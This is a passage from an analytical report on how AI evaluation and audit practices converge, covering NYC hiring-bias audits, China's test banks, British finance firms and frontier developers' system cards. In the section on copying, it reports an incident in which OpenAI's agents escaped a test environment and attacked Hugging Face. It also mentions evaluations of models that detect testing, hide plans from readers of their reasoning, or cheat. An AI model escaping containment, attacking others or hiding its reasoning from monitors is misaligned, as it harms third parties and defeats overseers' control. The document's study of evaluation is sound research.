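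The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool moves 80 of the men and 45 of the women forward. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for races and ethnicities, and for combinations such as Asian women.

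American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no such limit. An employer whose tool gets 0.75 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although the employer may be liable under other laws.

The ratio shows only whether groups advance at different rates. A tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1, even if it rejected many good candidates. The required categories also leave out age, disability and pregnancy. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) reports a talk by Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who said that when advocates asked about disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit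 Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) points out that bias also includes stereotyping in everyday exchanges with an AI system, where there are no selection rates to compare.

An auditor may also leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's worked example, Native American women are the only one of the 14 combinations of sex and race with a ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. They are 17 of 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could omit their ratio, though the summary would still have to give their number and selection rate. The exemption is reasonable, since one more success among the 17 would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. But it also means that a tool could disadvantage a small group for years without anyone having to publish the group's ratio.

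For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This method can miss bias too, because it ignores how far above the median people score. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if 18 of the top 20 scorers are men and the employer interviews only those 20, men have an 18% chance of an interview and women 2%, a ratio of 0.11. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argued before the law took effect that the median comparison cannot reliably detect bias, and found that it could also fail on real recruitment data.

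### What the auditors did

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Nearly all of them gave results only for the categories that the law requires. This is good evidence that auditors report on the same groups, especially as the city describes its calculations as a minimum. The reports came from only 11 auditors, three of whom produced more than half of them.

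However, auditors did not apply even the formula in the same way. An impact ratio divides a group's rate by the highest rate of any group, so it cannot be above 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that was, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Their data varied even more. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used test data. Some of the test data came from a random number generator, and some gave every group the same selection rate. Audits based on such data contain all the required ratios but show nothing about how the tool treats applicants.

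Most audits (83%) lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they included. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could actually be below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group being examined, and 28% could be if the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones. These are worst cases, not estimates of bias, but they show that a published ratio of 0.9 may be very weak evidence of the true ratio.

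The variation makes sense because the rule leaves auditors to settle how they get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners about this. Some auditors had to fight software vendors for data. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that would give excellent results. Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed that half of its applicants were women. Published reports ranged from bare tables of ratios to wider assessments of how an employer manages its tools.

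Two accounts by auditors show different responses to the law. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe how their firm, Eticas, adapted its broader bias-auditing method to the law's requirements and turned it into software. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes an audit that adds sections on governance and risk assessment to the required analysis, on the grounds that the analysis isn't rigorous without them. The law therefore doesn't prevent broader testing, but an employer that only wants to comply has no reason to pay for it.

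### Missing audits and weak enforcement

Most employers have not published anything. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their tools do not influence decisions enough to be covered. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot check this, a situation that Wright and colleagues call null compliance.

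Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, nine (about 2.3%) were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These figures can be consistent because the first is a share of ratios and the second a share of audits. Wright and colleagues had 13 distinct reports with an average of about 30 ratios each, and if 2.3% of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, about half of such reports will contain at least one. But neither figure can show how biased the city's hiring tools are, because employers with bad results have the strongest reason to keep them private.

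The city did little to find out. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an article by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city's department had checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has since agreed to make most of the comptroller's recommended changes.

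Coercive pressure was therefore weak during the period the studies cover. The law seems to have led few employers to publish an audit, but it largely determined which results the published audits contained.

### China's question banks

China's rules, unlike New York's, set a pass mark. In February 2024 a national cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document for companies that offer generative AI to the public. The document, translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, covers the training data, the model, the provider's safety measures and the assessment of all three. It was the basis for a later national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, according to a translator's note in CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence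 service*. That standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

These rules require a provider to cover prescribed categories of risk, build banks of test questions that meet a minimum size, test its model on a sample of the questions and reach a given pass rate. CSET also translated a contents list with separate sections for a bank that tests what the model generates and a bank that tests what it refuses to answer. Together, these fix the risks covered, the kind of test and the threshold, but leave more freedom over the tasks. Two providers could cover the same risks with quite different questions, because a minimum bank size does not determine their wording.

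A fixed pass rate can hide a rare but severe failure because it counts all failures equally and allows some of them. Suppose a provider asks its model 1,000 questions and requires 90% of the answers to be acceptable. The model fails only ten questions, each time by giving working instructions for making a poison. It scores 99%, the same as if it had been rude ten times, and it could fail another 90 questions and still pass. The dangerous answers are in the test file, but the score doesn't show how severe they are. A rule could fix this by failing any model that gives even one answer of a named kind.

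The failure may also never come up in the test. If the model gives such instructions once in every 10,000 questions, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen questions produce none is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. A service that answers five million similar questions a day would still give out the instructions about 500 times a day. An automatic fail doesn't help if the test never produces the failure. The provider needs testers who deliberately look for it, and a pass mark gives the provider no reason to hire them.

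Outsiders know very little about how much Chinese providers test beyond the minimum, and there seems to be no study of their tests comparable to those of New York's audits. A large provider might well do much more than the standard requires, since it has customers and a reputation to protect, or it might adjust its model until it passes and then stop. The Chinese standard is good evidence of how precisely a rule can specify a test, but there is hardly any evidence so far of how it affects the rest of providers' testing.

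### Financial firms without a prescribed test

For *Approaching Emergent Risks*, McGee (2024) interviewed one person at each of nine British financial firms between June and August 2023, including one firm that had decided against using AI. McGee reports that financial regulation requires firms to test models robustly and define clearly who is responsible for them. This is much looser than requiring a particular formula or pass rate.

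The firms still resembled each other in three respects. At all eight that used AI, people either approved its outputs before anyone acted on them or audited them afterwards. Testing was also standard, often both before a model went into use and periodically after that. Responsibility for AI risk lay mainly with the developers and product managers closest to each model, while a central risk team set the procedures and checked their work.

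McGee attributes this convergence partly to regulation, and the interviewees also connected oversight and testing with regulatory demands. But McGee thinks other causes must have contributed, and found that the details differed from firm to firm. At two firms, for instance, several people tested each model in different software. Four firms had only added AI to models they already used, so they kept their existing risk management. The four that used AI for new purposes had to change theirs.

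The firms that made changes mostly improved how they monitored AI and responded to problems. They largely did not change how they identified and assessed risks, and interviewees said they lacked good measures of AI risk. These firms were probably better at stopping a bad output before it reached a client than at discovering a kind of harm they had not thought of. Four interviewees recognised that the people overseeing AI can be fooled by an answer that is wrong but convincing. Human oversight could therefore fail in the same way at every firm that relies on it.

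Nine interviews are thin evidence for a whole industry. None of the interviewees worked in a risk team, and McGee spoke to each firm only once, so the study shows that the firms were alike in 2023 but not that they had become more alike. The main safeguard may well be older than AI, since one developer said that finance had used opaque models for 30 years, always with automatic checks and human overrides.

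### A named test or a named outcome

A rule can prescribe a test, an outcome or both. New York prescribes only a test. Auditors must calculate certain ratios, but the rule sets no minimum. A rule that prescribed only an outcome might forbid hiring tools from disadvantaging any protected group and leave the employer to prove that its tool complies. China prescribes both, although the outcome is only a score on the prescribed test. The British firms had a duty to test, but not to use any particular test.

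How uniform testing becomes seems to depend more on how precisely a rule specifies the test than on whether a rule exists. The best evidence comes from within New York, where auditors reported on the groups the rule named but differed in what it left open, such as the choice of test data and what else to examine. If regulation alone made testing uniform, their test data should have become uniform too. The financial firms in Britain also fit this pattern, sharing broad practices but differing in the details. But comparing hiring in New York with finance in Britain gives much weaker evidence, because the industries, the enforcement and the researchers' methods all differ.

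Conventions can also make testing more uniform where a rule's wording leaves choices open. Local Law 144 never mentions the four-fifths rule, but in nine of the interviews by Groves and colleagues, auditors brought it up as a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy their clients. An outcome rule could lead to uniformity in the same way. If a regulator accepts the impact ratio as sufficient proof from three employers, the fourth will probably submit one too.

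Outcome rules also work only if somebody can observe the outcome. An employer can count who got an interview, but a developer cannot count the attacks that its model might one day make possible, so a rule against dangerous models soon becomes a rule about tests. The regulator then mostly has to decide how much of the test to prescribe. New York's experience suggests that a rule should be strict about the data, because random numbers can pass for evidence, and should require some testing outside the named categories if the regulator wants any.

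It is less clear that these rules reduced variety. In New York there was some to lose, since Eticas already had its broader method. But auditing hiring software was a new business, and many employers had probably never had an audit, so even a narrow one was an addition. The city also took its impact ratio calculations from federal hiring guidelines, which had already shaped audits of hiring software. Nobody seems to have collected a comparable set of audits from before July 2023, or of Chinese providers' tests from before February 2024, so nobody can measure any fall in variety.

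Evaluators of advanced AI models, by contrast, already work in many ways, so a rule that specified a single test would displace more. That loss of variety could also be measured, provided that someone archives the evaluators' tasks and scoring before the rule arrives.

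## How developers and evaluators copy one another

Neither European nor American law prescribes a particular test for the most capable AI models, so developers and outside evaluators have to choose their own. Nobody knows how well any test predicts what a model will do once people use it. DiMaggio and Powell expected organizations facing this kind of uncertainty to copy each other.

### Why copying is sensible

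Suppose evaluators must choose between two tests for deception, A and B. Each has a hunch about which is better, and hunches are right 60% of the time. The first two evaluators favor A and use it. The third favors B, but she can see that the others chose A. If she gives their hunches the same weight as her own, A has a 60% chance of being better, so she should copy them. The fourth evaluator can't infer the third's hunch from her choice, so he is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone who comes later.

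Once ten evaluators use test A, it looks like the obvious choice. If ten independent hunches had favored A, the probability that it was the better test would be about 98%. But only the first two hunches influenced the choices, so the probability is about 69%. Economists call this an information cascade. Each evaluator chose sensibly, but the last eight followed the earlier choices, so the group never learned what those eight knew.

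Evaluators also have reasons to copy a test besides its quality. A familiar test takes less work to set up, and readers can compare a model's scores with those of other models. People will also forgive an evaluator more easily for missing a problem if everyone else missed it with the same test.

### What evaluators can see of each other's work

An evaluator can copy what is common, what prestigious organisations do, or what has worked. Heugens and Lander studied other fields and found hardly any effect of the last. Common practice is easy to see in AI because developers publish a report with most new models, called a system card, that lists many of the tests and outside testers.

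Evaluators can also see which of their peers have prestige. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only non-American body with access to Claude Mythos to judge its safety when Anthropic held the model back from release. Governments, companies and researchers rely on the institute's evaluations of more than 30 leading models. Copying the institute is therefore a safe way for another evaluator to look competent.

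It is much harder to see which tests have worked. If a test shows that a model could help someone make a weapon, the developer adds safeguards, and the attack that would have confirmed the result may never happen. If a test misses a danger, the danger may come to light only a year later, or someone may discover it and tell no one.

Accidents are the main exception. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter controls on training and evaluation after the attack, and new alignment tests that a model must pass before OpenAI's staff can use it widely. Other developers can copy these precautions knowing that a real failure prompted them. But the accident shows only that the old controls were inadequate. To learn whether the new controls are any better, evaluators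 will need years without another accident, or deliberate attempts to cause one.

### Three developers compared

The system cards and risk reports that the leading developers published in autumn 2026 are similar in some respects but not others. The table draws on OpenAI's card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It also uses two cards from November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and the Anthropic card that the commentator Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

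Some of the benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) in the table come from secondary sources. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists OpenAI's hacking scores. The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026), an article by AI-assisted staff, gives a score for one of Google's specialised models. The virology test comes from an earlier card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5. The table gives only examples, so a developer may run tests not listed in its column.

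| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk areas | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, automated AI research, misalignment | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement, misalignment | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control (including automated AI research) |
| Question sets | VCT, on virology (June) | HealthBench; difficult conversations based on real use | Fixed question sets on weapons |
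| Hacking benchmarks | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SRE-Bench, SEC-Bench Pro | SEC-Bench Pro (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Red teaming (deliberate attacks on the model) | Hidden instructions in material that agents read | Automated attackers and human red teamers | Attempts to get past safeguards on hacking and on chemical and biological harm |
| Other tests | Biology exercise with human participants; inspection of internal activity | Simulated workplaces; monitoring of written reasoning | Tests for cheating and overreach |
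| Outside testers | METR, UK AI Security Institute | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Gray Swan | Independent testers in all three misuse areas |

All three developers use outside testers, and all test their models for hacking, automated AI research, help with chemical and biological weapons, and actions against the developer's wishes. They also look for signs that a model can detect when it is being tested, which could make its good behaviour misleading.

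The overlap is smaller for particular tasks. Two of the six hacking benchmarks in the Anthropic and OpenAI columns appear in both. Both companies also test how well a model can control its written reasoning, because a model that can do this could hide its plans from anyone who reads that reasoning. OpenAI and Google both use SEC-Bench Pro.

A shared benchmark can serve different purposes. OpenAI uses ExploitGym to measure hacking skill, and also uses difficult problems from it to test whether the model resists a planted opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI also warns that scores in its older system cards are generally not comparable with those in new ones, because its datasets and grading have changed. Scores that two companies report on the same benchmark could be at least as hard to compare.

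All the benchmarks that two developers share in the table concern hacking, probably because a program can check whether an attack worked and publishing hacking tasks is less dangerous than publishing questions about making a virus more deadly. Copying may therefore make practice much more uniform for some risks than for others. The EU's Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of the kinds in Google's column, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Of these, only hacking has a shared benchmark in the table.

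Some tests are prominent at only one company. Google devotes a section to harmful manipulation, while Anthropic tests for malicious influence campaigns as part of its work on agents. OpenAI's tracked categories do not include manipulation. Anthropic examines activity inside the model, while OpenAI relies heavily on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write anything incriminating, and it accepts that it needs other methods.

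In Anthropic's biology exercise, 13 of the 16 people working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. These are estimates and don't come from a comparison with people who lacked the model. The exercise still took recruits, graders and time, whereas anyone can download a public question set in minutes. If evaluators copy the tests that are easiest to copy, tests that need little time and few people will spread faster than those that need more, even where the more demanding tests are more informative.

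Evaluators' reporting has varied more than the list of risks would suggest. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside organisations from 2023 to 2025. It scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it covered nine items, such as its limitations, the evaluators' access to the model, and how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The average score was 0.86, and four documents from Google DeepMind alone ranged from 0.56 to 1.44. A report can score well even if the test it describes is poor.

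The reports were most alike in what they left out. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero on the choice and payment of evaluators, and 13 scored zero on access. This could be imitation, since no company has to disclose what others keep private. But companies and their evaluators also have commercial reasons to keep contracts secret, and would do so without copying anyone.

### How safety frameworks spread

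Practices spread partly through written safety frameworks, in which developers set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what they would do about it. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 and has issued three revisions since. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

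Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that the wider discussion of such frameworks influenced it, and links to OpenAI's. It also lists what the frameworks have in common: identifying levels of ability that would be dangerous without extra safeguards, testing whether a model has reached them, planning safeguards in advance, and involving outsiders where appropriate.

Companies share this structure but define their thresholds differently. OpenAI judges models against levels called High and Critical, and GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical for hacking. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and Mowshowitz complains that it is unclear what score would have put the company's November model over the second. Readers therefore can't tell whether a model that crossed one company's threshold would have crossed another's.

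Copying between rivals may not fully explain Google's safety framework, because its first two versions came out in May 2024 and February 2025, the same months as the international AI summits in Seoul and Paris. According to Fortune (2025), Google promised in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and the results of its risk assessments. Companies that make similar public promises may write similar documents without looking at each other's. They may also break those promises. Fortune reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

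Bengio and colleagues point out that most of these practices remain voluntary, but a few jurisdictions are turning some of them into law. A framework that companies chose to adopt can then become compulsory for everyone else. This would combine mimetic and coercive pressure, and any weakness in the framework would carry over into the law.

### Shared software and task sets

Practices also spread through software. The UK institute publishes its methods and findings through Inspect, its open-source platform for evaluations. An Inspect evaluation combines a set of tasks, a procedure that runs the model through them, and a scorer that marks the results. An evaluator can take all three from someone else or replace any of them. Shared software makes evaluators' tools more alike, but it can make their tasks more varied, because evaluators who don't have to write the rest of the program have more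 time to invent tasks.

The risk lies in the parts nobody thinks to replace. Suppose the scorer for a hacking test looks for a password in the model's final message. If a model breaks in but saves the password to a file instead, the scorer marks this as a failure. Five evaluators using the same scorer will all underestimate the model, and their agreement will look like confirmation. But once one of them discovers the fault, the others can all use the correction.

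Developers also use task sets from specialist organisations. Anthropic used the VCT to assess its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and credited the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, with contributing to the evaluation. Staff who change employers also take methods with them. CEPA reports that the UK institute recruited staff from Google DeepMind and other leading developers, and that the institute now has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before release.

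### Common threats, common laws or imitation?

Developers might also be alike because they face the same dangers and the same rules. This explanation is convincing for risk areas, where companies that had never read each other's reports might have arrived at much the same list. The four risks in Google's column are the four in the EU Code, published in July 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also covers them. In a November 2025 report, Google DeepMind still treated its work on misalignment as exploratory, but by October 2026 loss of control was a full part of its assessment. Anthropic now has a compliance framework alongside its own voluntary policy.

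Competition might explain why two companies use ExploitGym in particular, since neither the Code nor the danger of hacking does. noze lists GPT-6 Astra at 42.4% on ExploitGym and Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4%, and a company can only show that it is ahead of a rival on a test that both models have taken. Such competition would make tests more uniform even if every company were certain which test was best.

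The Epoch Capabilities Index is a more likely case of imitation. The research group Epoch AI uses it to combine many benchmark results into a single measure of a model's general ability. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview mentioned the company's own version. By November OpenAI had one too, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index. No law requires either version. But the two companies may each have taken the idea directly from Epoch, and both have good reason to measure whether AI progress is speeding up.

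Better data on when each developer adopted a test would help to separate these explanations. If a new law is the cause, several developers should adopt the test at about the same time, close to the date the law applies. If a new threat is the cause, several should adopt it at about the same time, soon after an incident. If developers are imitating one another, one developer, often a prestigious one, should adopt it first and the others later.

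Shared errors would be stronger evidence of copying, because two evaluators are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected its HealthBench scores for GPT-6 Astra after finding that it had set up the test wrongly. If another developer had published scores using the same faulty settings, it would probably have taken those settings from OpenAI or a common source. To look for shared errors, researchers would need evaluators' settings and scoring code, including old versions.

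A third clue is whether evaluators keep tests that no longer distinguish between models. Keeping them may be a sign of copying, since an evaluator who chooses tests for their usefulness should drop them. OpenAI's record mostly favours usefulness, since it dropped two tests of hidden instructions because recent models had nearly perfect scores. Its replacement test still separated the models, even though both scored above 96%. GPT-6 Astra failed to resist 0.21% of attacks, while an earlier model failed to resist 3.77%, about 18 times as many. Evaluators can also keep an easy test for a good reason, such as checking that an old weakness has not returned.

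ExploitBench will soon provide a clearer case. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark and 39% on a version dated June to August 2026, so the original can no longer show that a later model is better at hacking. If developers keep reporting the original without the newer version, they probably care more about using a familiar benchmark than about how much its scores reveal.

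Someone could test how much imitation matters by listing every named benchmark in the main system cards and risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from September 2026 to the end of 2028. The share of these benchmarks that at least two companies report should be higher in 2028 than in autumn 2026, and it should rise more for hacking than for biological weapons. Most of the benchmarks that spread should do so in sequence, with the second company publishing at least one card without the benchmark after the first has reported it. If the share rises mainly because companies add the same benchmarks in their first cards after a new law or a serious incident, common pressures explain the change better than copying.

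## Professional standards, credentials and agreed good practice

Evaluators who imitate each other can copy only the methods they see. A profession could make AI evaluation more uniform than imitation does, because it teaches its methods, tests newcomers on them and sometimes expels people who ignore them. DiMaggio and Powell described this as normative pressure. It is still weak in AI evaluation, which is barely a profession, but several groups have started to write down good practice.

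### How far AI evaluation is a profession

An occupation usually becomes a profession when people do it full time, train for it in specialised courses, form associations, adopt codes of conduct and need a certificate or licence. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), uses interviews with 15 professionals and experts to examine how close AI assurance has come to this. Assurance includes evaluation but also covers audits of how a company manages its AI.

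Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies in Britain offer AI assurance goods and services, and that about 80 of them specialise in it. But their interviewees disagreed about what the work consists of. Those with a background in finance thought "audit" had a precise regulatory meaning and shouldn't be used loosely, while others found the word useful for explaining their services to clients.

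Training is even less settled. The interviewees wanted evaluators to understand data science, law and risk management, but doubted that one person could know all three well, so they favoured mixed teams. Some thought the best recruits would be people who had done similar work in finance or cybersecurity. Evaluators who come from several older professions have no shared training to make them alike, so the field will probably stay varied at least until universities teach a standard course in AI evaluation.

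Nobody needs a licence to evaluate an AI model. Interviewees generally supported certifying people and accrediting organisations, but disagreed about who should do it, and some doubted that certificates would make practice consistent enough to improve it. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms. Evaluators of hiring software and of biological risks would then learn different things, and practice would converge more within each specialism than across the field. The British government's assurance roadmap of September 2025 starts with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later support certification. In Europe, the AI Office's planned scores for outside evaluators may serve as a credential before any professional body creates one.

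The AI Evaluator Forum is the nearest thing to a professional association for evaluators of advanced models. It has a code of sorts, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), these conditions cover access to the model, payment that depends on the result, and when evaluators should step aside. They do not govern the choice of tests. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under test, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. The Forum has since asked for more in an open letter of September 2026, which has over 100 signatories and covers evaluators who work inside a developer. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar the leading AI companies from owning or governing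 these evaluators.

People who move between developers, government institutes and outside evaluators already spread some of the habits that a course would teach. Lawmakers' demand for audits could help the rest spread faster. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do. If a law requires an audit, somebody has to decide who may carry it out, and that decision usually turns a loosely organized occupation into a profession faster than its members would have done alone.

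### The case for more agreement

Developers have often changed how they run a test from one model to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* gives an example from AIME, a mathematics competition. OpenAI had its o1 model answer each question 64 times and scored the most common answer. For o3, the next model, it used eight answers per question. It later seems to have dropped this voting and let the model use software tools.

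The number of votes can greatly affect a model's score. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. The most common of eight answers is right about 71% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties, and the most common of 64 is right about 95% of the time. A reader who sees only the benchmark's name and the two scores would think the second score came from a much better model, although both came from the same one.

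Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* cites a 2023 finding that changing only a question's formatting could move a model's score by up to 76 points. This is an extreme case from an older generation of models, but evaluators can only find out whether a current model has the same weakness by trying several formats.

Readers could allow for such differences if evaluators reported them, but they mostly don't. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length or the model's temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Both the developer and an outsider had published results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. For these, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the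 details on average, and the developers gave none. Staufer and colleagues found that most reports also omit the evaluators' backgrounds.

Evaluators rarely check each other's results. In the data Reuel and colleagues analysed, 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. Different organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and 94 of these (51.9%) showed a gap of more than 5%. Among all combinations with more than one reporting party, however, the share with such a gap was only 7.2%. Reuel and colleagues also do not account for chance. If a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right, two runs with identical settings will differ by more than five points over 40% of the time.

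When two evaluators get different results, they cannot tell whether the cause is chance or a mistake unless both have recorded what they did. This is a strong case for common reporting and a decent one for common rules on how to run a test. The case for everyone running the same test is much weaker, because ten evaluators could fully report their settings for ten different benchmarks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that evaluations of what models can do are almost ubiquitous but vary greatly in rigour. Evaluators could fix this too without having any tasks in common.

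### What the official guidance asks for

Most of the official guidance so far comes from a few closely connected bodies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on testing language models with automated benchmarks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes the list as being about automated evaluations in particular. The UK AI Security Institute's account of the list, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, includes among the open questions how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be. Members had therefore not settled on a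 report format, although that seems the easiest thing to agree on.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a program, often another language model, can score. The table sorts its main recommendations by what they would make more uniform.

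| Kind | What evaluators should do | What they still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | State the purpose of the evaluation and what it leaves out; record settings, safeguards and every change to the procedure; give margins of error; mention any sign that the model knew it was in a test | The format of the report |
| Process | Define the ability before measuring it; tune prompts on separate questions; run several trials; check automated marks against human ones; begin with small runs; keep full logs and read transcripts; look for cheating | The number of trials, the prompts, and who or what does the marking |
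| Choice of test | Survey public benchmarks; check that the questions fit the purpose; avoid tests that are too easy or too hard; prefer varied questions and guard against leaked ones; consider cost and whether others have published results | The benchmark |

Most of the detail is in the first two rows, and the document does not require any particular benchmark. If evaluators followed it closely, their records and procedures would become much more similar, but they could still test for different things. Some of the recommendations should also help them find errors directly. For example, an evaluator who reads the transcripts may notice that a model failed because it misunderstood the instructions, or that it passed because it found the answer online.

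The International Network says that evaluators comparing models should always score answers the same way but may need to word the prompts differently for each model. A prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another, so giving both the same prompt can understate what the second can do.

A small evaluator who follows the network's advice on splitting up a benchmark would avoid one error but, if the benchmark is small, make another more likely. The network suggests that evaluators use 70–80% of a benchmark's questions to improve their prompts and settings, and keep 20–30% for the final score, so that they don't choose settings that happen to suit the final questions. With a benchmark of 100 questions, that leaves perhaps 25 for the score. A result of 50% then has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, compared with about 10 points if all 100 had counted. The network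 calls this split a rule of thumb and says that very large benchmarks don't need such a large share for tuning.

### How neutral guidance can still steer

The document requires no particular test, but its scope may influence which tests evaluators choose. It covers only existing evaluations and gives no instructions for building new ones. It also leaves out red teaming, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps people, assessments that need an expert, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Anthropic's biology exercise and an attack on a simulated company network would both fall outside its scope.

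The network has reasons for this. It expects automated tests to be among the first that new evaluators run, and it refers readers to other guidance on agents and human studies. It also recommends combining several kinds of test and warns that automation favours abilities that are easy to mark. But a new evaluator with little money will find detailed instructions for the cheap tests and only a list of links for the expensive ones. The document advises starting with a survey of public benchmarks, mentions that software such as Inspect comes with many already installed, and notes that other people's published results can be useful for checking one's own. Each piece of advice is sensible, but together they lead newcomers towards tests that other people already use.

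Another recommendation, which could affect error detection more directly, is that evaluators check on a small set of questions that their results are broadly consistent with the developer's or with other published scores, and investigate large gaps. This is meant to catch cases in which the evaluator has been running a damaged copy of the model. But suppose a developer reports that its model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks when the true figure is 60%. An evaluator with a working test gets 60%, sees the gap and spends a week looking for a mistake in her own set-up. Another evaluator uses the same faulty scoring program as the developer, gets 40% and has no gap to investigate. The check works better if evaluators also examine a sample of the results that agree.

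The guidance documents are also becoming more alike. The network's document refers to NIST AI 800-2 about ten times and takes its three principles for designing a test from it: comparable results, realistic conditions and controlled cost. This is efficient and spares evaluators contradictory advice, but a mistake in one American draft could reach evaluators in all ten members of the network, including those whose own experts never examined the point.

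*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government's industry department, sets out reporting principles that should apply to every kind of evaluator. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) covers designing, running and reporting tests, but defines a safety evaluation as a measure of how readily a model causes or contributes to harm, rather than what it is able to do. The network's guidance mostly covers what models are able to do and excludes how readily they cause harm, so an evaluator would need both documents to test both well.

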